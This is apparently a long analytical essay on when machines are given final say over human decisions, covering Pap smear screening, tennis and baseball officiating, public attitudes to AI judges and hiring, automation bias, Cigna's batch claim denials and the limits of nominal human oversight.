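To check a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory worker searches tens of thousands of cells under a microscope for a few that might become cancer. The work is tiring and most slides are normal. American rules limit each worker to 100 slides a day and require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the slides workers pass as normal.

NeoPath first sold its AutoPap machine to recheck Pap smear slides that a person had already passed. It then asked the FDA to let the machine read slides first and clear some on its own. An advisory panel turned this down in September 1996. NeoPath came back with results from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. In January 1998 the panel voted 8 to 0 to support approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. Oncology News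 International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that in the main study, at five laboratories, AutoPap missed fewer abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms than the usual practice.

The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. According to the approval record, which Beudamed reproduces, the machine identifies up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review and selects at least 15% for a second human review. So for every 1,000 slides, up to 250 could be reported as normal without anyone having seen them, while people would read the rest, at least 150 of them twice. ChestLink divides chest X-rays in much the same way.

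The later record is mixed. Henry Kitchener and colleagues tested AutoPap's successor and a rival system in England, in a trial of more than 70,000 samples published in 2011. The successor's "no further review" verdicts, the part of the work done without a person, were very reliable. But computer-assisted reading as a whole, in which the machine mostly directed a person to suspicious areas, was about 8% less sensitive to serious precancerous disease than unassisted reading by a person.

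Manufacturers nevertheless focused on assisting the human. The ThinPrep Imaging System finds the areas of a slide that a person should examine, according to its FDA summary. A newer AI system from the same product line displays suspicious cells in a gallery for a person to interpret. Products like these may be easier to sell, because they save time on every slide and leave a professional responsible for the result.

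A different test has since made the question less important. England, Australia and several other countries now test samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Most women test negative and nobody examines their cells, so laboratories have stopped reading far more than a quarter of the slides, with much less argument over whether a machine should have the final word. People tend to see a virus test as a measurement and a computer's reading of a slide as a judgement, even when both lead to the same all-clear letter.

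### Tennis dropped its line judges and baseball kept its umpire

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and recorded voices in 2025. The system makes every "out" and "fault" call, but a chair umpire still runs the match. The All England Club had tested it at the 2024 tournament and judged it "sufficiently robust", ATP Tour reported. The Australian and US Opens had already made the change, according to ABC News' *Wimbledon tennis tournament replaces line judges with technology in break with tradition*. The French Open still used line judges when Wimbledon made its decision. On its clay courts, the ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect.

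The objections to Wimbledon replacing line judges with recorded voices were mostly about tradition and the loss of about 300 officials' jobs. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said the change was "not a money-saving exercise". Players tended to like it. Adrian Mannarino said "you cannot complain against the machine", according to Journal-News' *Wimbledon gets rid of line judges in favor of recorded voices*.

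Particle's *Wimbledon Ditches Line Judges for Fully Automated Calling System* notes that the club kept about 80 of the officials as match assistants in case the system failed. In 2025, its operators switched off part of it by mistake during a match between Sonay Kartal and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, and it missed three calls in one game. The chair umpire made two of the calls and had the players replay the point on which the third was missed.

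In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a camera system that has the final word when a player appeals an umpire's call on a pitch. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate first decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over the plate. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then appeal. Each team starts with two appeals and loses one only if the umpire was right, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*.

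Players appeal rarely. Three weeks into the season they had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, about four a game, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. That implies roughly 156 calls a game, of which the machine changed about two. Figures from later in the season, in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, show who was right:

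| Who appealed | Appeals | Calls overturned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | 2,296 | 1,363 | 59.4% |
| Batter | 2,064 | 978 | 47.4% |
| Pitcher | 92 | 32 | 34.8% |

The machine seems to influence many more calls than it overturns. Walks, which a batter gets after four pitches outside the zone, rose in the first month or so to their highest rate since 1950. Deseret News (2026) links this to a tighter strike zone. The reversals themselves should have made walks rarer, because catchers and pitchers, who appeal to turn balls into strikes, won 1,395 appeals while batters won 978. A likelier explanation is that umpires have tightened their own zones to match the machine's, so it may increasingly influence even the roughly 97% of calls that go unchallenged.

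The two sports settled differently partly because a strike zone, unlike a tennis line, isn't painted on the ground. The old rule set the zone's height by the batter's shoulders, waist and knees as he prepared to swing, which left a lot to the umpire's judgment. For the machine, the league had to redefine the zone as 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. For a man six feet tall, it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Tennis could automate its existing rule, but using baseball's new zone for every pitch would have changed the game more abruptly.

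Removing the umpire's call would also have saved very little labour. The plate umpire would still be needed to rule on plays such as runners sliding into home, whereas a line judge only calls lines. The umpires' union had agreed in 2019 to cooperate in developing the system, so it was not the main obstacle.

Baseball may be at an earlier stage than tennis. Wimbledon let players appeal to cameras from 2007, and kept its line judges for another 17 tournaments before it let the cameras make every call. The appeals gave players years to see how often the cameras were right. Baseball's appeals have started well. Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, reported after the first weekend that the consensus was that the system makes the game better, though some sceptics remained.

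### What the cases share

Three features recur in these cases, although none of them appears in every one.

| Decision | Can people check the answer? | Is it too fast or too frequent for people? | What happens if the machine fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a lift | Yes, on arrival | No | Passengers use another lift or the stairs |
| Shocking a heart | Yes, later, from the recorded rhythm | Too fast | An ambulance may arrive in time |
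| Clearing a smear | Only by reading the slide again, or if disease appears | Too many slides to read carefully | The next routine smear may find the problem |
| Calling a tennis ball out | Yes, on replay | Fast, though people managed | The umpire calls it or the players replay the point |

People can come to trust a machine when they can check its answers. Airlines were able to remove the flight engineer partly because regulators could compare accident records, and IDx-DR gained trust partly because specialists could examine the same eyes. Being able to check is not enough by itself. Anyone can see whether a train stopped in the right place, but Paris has converted old lines to run without drivers and London has not. Checking is not always necessary either. A laboratory that uses AutoPap's "no further review" verdict learns of most individual mistakes late or never, so the FDA relied on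 the machine's average performance instead.

The need for speed explains well why defibrillators were given the final word, but not why lifts were, since human operators had no trouble keeping up. It also doesn't explain why governments still insist that a human decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, even though a president may have ten minutes to do so.

Errors are easier to tolerate when there is a convenient fallback, but doctors implant defibrillators despite a poor one because patients would be worse off without the device. Where there is no fallback, people sometimes keep a human even in a lift. At five of New York's deepest subway stations, where some riders descend as far as 180 feet, attendants still worked in the lifts long after the job had vanished from offices. TWU Local 100's *Elevator Positions are Saved* (2018) announced that the transit authority had dropped a plan to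 remove them that year. When the authority later tried to move about two dozen attendants to cleaning jobs, citing new lifts with better security and communications, a judge ordered it to keep them in place until further hearings. Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* reports that she reasoned that removing the attendants amounted to closing access to the stations. The hearings were to consider whether their removal would unlawfully deny a service to disabled riders.

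## Do people object to machines deciding, or only to machines deciding badly?

In the 1950s many people were wary of lifts without operators, probably because they doubted that the lifts were safe. Years of uneventful rides removed that doubt. They would not have removed an objection in principle, which is that a machine should not make a particular decision however accurate it is.

Experiments can separate objections in principle from doubts about accuracy by making the machine at least as accurate as the human and seeing whether people still want the human. In these experiments, many people prefer the human when the two are equally accurate, but choose the machine when it is more accurate by a large enough margin.

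Few people object to machine judgment in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Those tasks have a right answer and don't determine anyone's punishment. The objections appear when a decision affects someone's life or liberty.

### When the machine is the better surgeon

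*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, mostly with American and Canadian adults. In one scenario, a car has hit a child, and an operation could prevent paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor decided to operate, and others read that a computer made that decision. The operation succeeded in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the acceptability of the doctor's role in the decision at 3.43 and the computer's at 2.71. The gap was wider for a military drone strike, at 3.53 for a colonel and 1.90 for a computer, and it was not significantly narrower when the strike succeeded.

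A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was sound, since a reckless choice can turn out well. The last study was a better test because it gave success rates and asked people to choose who should decide about the child's operation:

| Success rates | Chose the doctor | Chose the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Both 75% | 93% | 7% |
| Doctor 75%, computer 95% | 28% | 72% |

Nearly everyone preferred the doctor when the two had equal success rates, but 72% chose the computer when it failed only a fifth as often. At most the other 28% objected in principle, and some of them may not have believed the computer's 95% success rate. Other participants rated either the doctor or the computer without comparing them, and the success rate made no detectable difference to their ratings. Outside experiments, people rarely see the two records side by side, so they may be less willing to accept a better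 machine than the table suggests.

Bigman and Gray argue that people object because machines seem to lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. But their measure of thinking, which includes abilities such as planning, is close to a measure of competence. In the scenario where the operation succeeded, the computer's perceived inability to think explained part of the gap, while its perceived inability to feel had no significant effect. Giving the computer an expressive voice that claimed to have emotions also did not make it significantly more acceptable. Some of the aversion may therefore be doubt about how well machines think.

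### A hearing before an AI judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings from 1 to 7. In each case, either a human or an algorithm ruled against the fictional John Smith, refusing him a refund for a camera, denying him bail or giving him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, proceedings decided by the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than those decided by a human. In the second, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

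The first experiment found no evidence that the gap was wider for the prison sentence than for the camera. That is surprising if people object specifically to machines that punish.

The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could trace how the decision had come about. In the second experiment, each raised the fairness rating by almost 0.3:

hearing 0.287 + traceable decision 0.295 = 0.582, compared with a gap of 0.578

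An AI judge with both features therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge with neither. A human judge with both still seemed fairer than an AI judge with both, because the features help human judges about as much as they help AI judges. A critic of robot judges argues in The Nation (2026) that they only compute and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. Chen and colleagues' participants did see some value in a hearing before an algorithm, though they were reading about John Smith's case rather than arguing their own.

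All participants read that the judge, human or algorithm, was highly accurate, but they still rated the algorithm as less accurate. The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained 57% of the fairness gap, while beliefs about whether the judge understood John and whether he had a voice explained only 14%. These estimates rest on strong causal assumptions. Still, they suggest that people can remain unconvinced when researchers tell them two judges are equally accurate, so experiments of this kind probably overstate how many objections are to machines deciding at all.

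A machine that outperforms judges is also becoming less hypothetical. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every language model tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is better evidence of consistency than of justice, because a program that always returned the average would get a perfect score even if the average sentence was far too harsh.

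Some people have a principle that favours the machine. *Heartless Rulez!* (Schenk, 2025) surveyed 793 Swiss students about AI in criminal courts and found that both its consistency and its lack of empathy affected how acceptable they thought it was. Equal treatment may matter most to people who expect to be treated worse than others. Kim and Peng's 2024 study of AI judges found greater approval among ethnic minorities, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies.

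People who use generative AI do not seem much more willing to accept its risks in the legal system. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) found no significant link between use and acceptance of those risks.

### What a human is worth to a job applicant

In the most direct recent test, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would rather face (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it.

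| Change to the system | Effect on the chance that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
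| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 points |

Applicants did not value human involvement more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests they wanted a human for more than catching errors. Having a human involved was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal barely changed.

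This is good evidence that people want a human partly for reasons other than accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they object in principle to machines deciding, because a large cut in errors changed applicants' choices about as much as having a human involved did. The average effect doesn't show how many applicants would refuse an AI decision at any level of accuracy, and no system in the experiment had an error rate below 10%. Wang and colleagues also note that applicants may doubt that an appeal works when a system makes many errors, which would make appeals look less valuable as a safeguard than they are.

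### Is the human only a symbol?

In a survey about driverless trains, most respondents wanted a mock driver's cab. A mock cab can't stop a train or prevent an accident, so its value has to be symbolic or reassuring.

Something similar may be true of judges. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) reported two more experiments, with 7,651 people, in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. The fairness gap disappeared when a human judge consulted an algorithm but kept final authority, even if the judge's review was minimal. Such a review catches few errors, so participants seem to have cared more about a human having final authority than about how the human used it. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

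The human judge fully closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may fit with Kim and Peng's finding about minorities. Someone who distrusts human judges has more reason to consider an AI judge and less reason to be reassured when a human approves its decision.

Symbols can have practical effects. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which the more a court or legislature used AI, the less moral authority people granted to the result. Fewer people may also obey a court that loses its moral authority. Symbolism explains well why people accept a human who does very little, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to want one who does more.

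### Must a person do the punishing?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. This is called the expressive theory of punishment, and it suggests an argument against machine sentencing:

1. Punishment expresses a community's blame.
2. Only someone capable of blaming can express blame.
3. A machine can't blame anybody.
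4. A machine can therefore have someone locked up, but it can't punish.

The second step is the weakest. A war memorial can express a community's grief without feeling any. Similarly, a mandatory minimum sentence expresses the legislature's blame, although the judge who imposes it did not choose its length and may think it unjust. On this view, a jury could convict, software could calculate the length of the sentence and a judge could read it out. Defenders of the theory can answer that the length itself expresses blame, since a twenty-year sentence expresses more than a two-year one. But that would also count against the federal sentencing grid, which largely determined the length of sentences in advance until 2005.

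In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti emphasizes that jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place, live with doubt about the evidence and accept responsibility for the verdict. The same article cites a possible reply from the legal historian James Whitman, who suggested that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors moral comfort by letting twelve people share the responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". If courts deliberately made the burden lighter, it is harder to argue that a just verdict depends on how heavily it weighs on anyone, although each juror would still feel some of that burden and a machine would feel none.

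### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Another argument starts from what the state owes the person it judges:

1. Before the state takes away someone's liberty, it owes that person reasons and a chance to answer them.
2. Someone has to stand behind the reasons, which means taking questions, being willing to reconsider and accepting blame for mistakes.
3. Only a person can do all of this.
4. The state therefore owes people a human decision.

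The legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron are often cited for the first step. Fuller defined a court case by the right to present evidence and reasoned arguments, and Waldron argued that law respects people by treating them as having a view of their own. European law partly adopts the conclusion. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by a machine, and rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome.

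In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on individual treatment, or on harm to others. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He also thinks human decisions get too much credit, because judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

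The second step describes an ideal that human institutions often fail to meet. American juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can sue a judge for a bad ruling. A narrower right, to have a human review a machine's decision, is easier to defend. It gives people somebody to argue with and leaves most decisions to the machine if the machine is better.

Later review might not be enough if a judge's conscience is needed from the start. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that a judge must be able to see where the legal logic points and say, "I cannot do this." The article concedes that conscience rarely enters into most cases, but adds that a case that looks routine can turn out to need it. If software handled the routine cases, somebody would still have to notice these exceptions.

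### Should killing weigh on someone?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, holds that decisions to use violent force "must not be delegated to machines". One argument is that killing is so serious that whoever does it should understand what they are doing, and a machine can't. If a machine picks the target and fires, a person dies without anyone having considered that particular death.

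The best reply is that this weight does the victim no good unless it changes what happens. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many bystanders as soldiers would, insisting on soldiers would lead to more innocent deaths to preserve a feeling in the people doing the killing. The commander who sent the weapon out could also feel responsible, as an officer who lays a minefield can.

Feeling the weight of a decision might sometimes change it. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed implanting the American nuclear launch code next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill the volunteer with a knife to get it. Fisher wanted the president to face one real death before ordering millions. Friends at the Pentagon objected that this might distort the president's judgment and that he might never press the button. But this is an argument for human control based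 on its consequences, so it would fail if a machine were reliably more restrained than a president, although nobody has a way to demonstrate that for nuclear war.

### What people accept once a system is running

People's answers to researchers are a poor guide to what they will use. In a 2023 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. By 2025, 43% of organisations in a survey of American human resources professionals were using AI for some part of their work. Many applicants may not know when AI is involved, and others need the job. Wang and colleagues' respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway.

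Passengers have been even more accommodating. Paris's Line 4 is still busy without drivers or mock cabs, which suggests that unease about driverless trains rarely keeps people from riding them. Riding a train doesn't necessarily mean approving of it, though, since the alternative may be a slow bus.

Courts are harder to predict, because a defendant can't choose another court and no country is known to have let AI pass criminal sentences. Disapproval can also last for decades without ending a practice. Biały and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans called automated risk scores for parole unacceptable, long after parole boards had begun using them.

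Public anger can stop a system already running, though. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used a formula to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted. The formula relied partly on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40% of the grades. Students protested, and within days the government dropped the formula and used the teachers' grades instead. Many students objected to being judged by their school's record, which sounds like a matter of principle. But many of them had also lost university places because of the formula, and the teachers' grades were generally higher.

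## Does the person who signs still decide?

In the fairness experiments, people were satisfied with a human judge who had the final say, even one who barely reviewed the algorithm's answer. Such a judge keeps formal authority, but if the review never changes the algorithm's answer, that answer determines the outcome.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The loan officer with sixty files and time to read six is sensible to sign the rest unread. It is less sensible to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should lead one to reject it, a tendency called automation bias. People with this bias may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow bad advice despite seeing the evidence against it.

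### Doctors given wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

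| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any advice. The system also wasn't a real product. Real software should be wrong less than 30% of the time, but radiologists who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

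Newer trials have found the same problem with language models. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. In the cancer cases, their correct answers fell from 23 out of 25 to 12. Senior trainees' accuracy barely changed, falling from 90.7% to 89.3%.

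Experience protected these senior trainees much better than it did the experts reading mammograms, possibly because the cases described the findings in words, so a trained reader could easily see that the AI's estimate didn't fit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer more when a machine's answer is harder to check. It also finds that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

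Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors trained in AI received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. All were free to ignore it. According to Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the errors lowered scores by about 14 percentage points.

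*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased. The doctors who benefit most from the model may therefore be least able to tell when it is wrong.

These are all experiments, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) cautions that direct evidence from everyday breast imaging is still limited.

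### Fading skill, blame and volume

People also lose skills they no longer use. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research showing that pilots' skills fade and their awareness generally declines as automation takes over more of the flying. A pilot may then have to take control at the hardest moment of the flight with less practice than pilots used to have.

Blame can push people towards the machine's answer. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if an AI had spotted it. Yet Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Both effects are possible because people have a reason to check the machine if they must answer for every careless decision, but a reason to agree with it if they must answer only for disagreeing.

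Volume can make checking impossible however skilled or conscientious the person is. The most notorious example comes from American health insurance.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes how one of the country's largest insurers handled these reviews. Cigna's system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

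Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for the two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment of routine claims and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. A denied claim can still leave the patient with the bill. One man appealed over a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

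Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors had done so by using PxDx. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

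In that ruling, the judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage. The judge allowed claims about how Cigna handled its duties to go forward but dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves, because they had not shown which terms of their plans entitled them to payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing. Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

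The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed timetable, written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would continue until March 2027. The California court has not yet decided how much reviewing Cigna's doctors did. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

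### What rules requiring a human achieve

Many governments require a human to oversee their algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and finds three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having a person approve each decision without really reviewing it. Others rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. A third group requires "meaningful" oversight, but none of those documents defines it.

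Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. When London police tested live facial recognition, for example, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges do depart from risk scores, but Green considers this typically harmful, because judges often jail people the algorithm would release and treat black defendants more harshly.

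The evidence is less clear for judges than for the police because some departures, like those that spared young offenders in Virginia, may be deliberate choices rather than mistakes.

Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, decisions should count as fully automated if humans agree with an algorithm too often. That gives an agency a reason to cite its override rate as proof that humans are in charge.

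### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A human reviewer overrides 50 of its decisions, correcting 10 errors and making 40 right decisions wrong.

final errors = 50 − 10 + 40 = 80

The reviewer has added 30 errors. The override rate is 5%, exactly the machine's error rate, so it might look ideal to an auditor. Here is the same reviewer beside three others:

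| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides at random (average) | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Reviewer in the example | 50 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Knows the machine's weak spots | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The reviewer in the example finds errors four times as often as chance would, but still does more harm than good if every error is equally bad. In that case, a reviewer has to be right in more than half of the overrides to help. This reviewer would help if the corrected errors were more than four times as harmful as the new ones, which could be true if the 10 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 40 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans.

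A rate of zero is just as hard to interpret, as with the loan officer who signed every recommendation.

A better test is to slip in cases with known answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer catches. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scanner screens. An agency could also investigate a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer's decision matched the machine's output.

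### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never worked out what was happening, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

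American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The controls also let the two pilots make opposite movements without either feeling what the other was doing. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. American regulations nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it.

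Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, and recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill, so some of the blame was fair. But blaming the pilots alone would have left the sensors and controls unchanged.

The person nearest the machine doesn't always take the blame when it fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and reports blamed the software. Its operators could not have known it was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

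### Who still decides in the five fields

People who sign off on a machine's decisions have real authority if they have time to judge the case, information that doesn't come from the machine, and freedom to disagree without being punished. They should also override the machine mainly when it is wrong.

| Who signs | Time | Independent information | Freedom to depart | Do overrides catch mistakes? |
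|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro driver | Seconds | A view of the platform and track | Can brake at any time | Not always in time, as in Washington in 2009 |
| Airline captain | Seconds to hours | A colleague and the view outside, but many shared sensors | Final authority by law | Sometimes, though not on Flight 447 |
| Judge | Usually days or more | The case file and the hearing | Wide, though reappointment can depend on politicians | Disputed, because judges and scores have different aims |
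| US president | Perhaps ten minutes | Very little | Complete, in law | No record to judge by |
| Physician | From seconds to an hour | The patient or the scan, if the physician looks | Limited by fear of lawsuits | Usually for one misread heart rhythm, rarely for the planted mammogram errors |

By these tests, judges have the most real authority. Metro drivers and captains have real authority mainly in emergencies. Physicians vary the most, since the same licence covers a doctor who examines a patient for half an hour and one who signs fifty denials in ten seconds. The president has more formal authority than anyone else in the table but may have the least chance to use it well.

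### Is a weak check better than none?

Someone who almost always agrees with the machine might still disagree when it matters most, as Stanislav Petrov did when he reported a missile warning as a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer who adds 30 errors per 1,000 cases would also prevent one disaster in every 100,000. That is 3,000 extra errors for each disaster prevented. The reviewer is then worth keeping if the disaster is more than 3,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, which is true of an accidental nuclear war but not of a wrongly denied blood test.

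The reviewer still has to notice the exceptional case, and some evidence suggests that people can. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a computer's risk score for each family. A fault made some of the scores wrong for a time, and a study that Green cites as an exception found that staff overrode many of the errors. The staff had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records, while the Cigna doctors reportedly never opened the patient's file.

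Green worries most that a human check makes officials comfortable with an algorithm they would otherwise reject. He would require agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human check works, then win public approval before using the algorithm. An agency could still keep a weak check for emergencies, but it couldn't use that check as a reason to trust a bad algorithm.

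## Which features kept human authority in place?

Humans can keep final authority for decades even when they barely check the machine, so something besides the quality of their checking must protect that authority. We can test the usual explanations, such as unions and liability, by asking whether each is necessary or sufficient for human authority to last.

A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) gives the example of HIV, which is necessary for AIDS. HIV was also sufficient when everyone infected eventually developed AIDS, but treatment has changed that. If strong unions were necessary for human authority, every field that kept human authority would have a strong union. If they were sufficient, every field with a strong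 union would have kept human authority.

### Ten cases side by side

The table compares five cases where the human stayed and five where a machine took over. The cockpit rows are about whether a crew member stays, since the captain has final authority either way. "Paris" means the converted lines. A question mark shows a doubtful entry.

Three columns need definitions. Workers can "block change" if they are organised well enough to shut down the service or delay the machine's approval, even if they didn't stop it. The human is "liable" if an injured person would normally sue the decision-maker rather than an employer. Stakes are "catastrophic" if one wrong decision could kill at least a hundred people.

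| Case | Did the human stay? | Workers can block change | Human is liable | Objection in principle | Catastrophic stakes | High conversion cost | Law requires a human | No agreed measure of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London metro | Yes | Yes | No | No | No? | Yes | No | No |
| Second pilot | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No? |
| Sentencing | Yes | No? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes? | Yes |
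| Nuclear launch | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes? |
| Physician sign-off | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No? | No? | No? | Yes | No? |
| Paris metro | No | Yes | No | No | No? | Yes? | No | No |
| Flight engineer | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No? | No |
| Lifts | No | Yes? | No | No | No | No? | No | No |
| Defibrillators | No | No | Yes? | No | No? | No | No | No |
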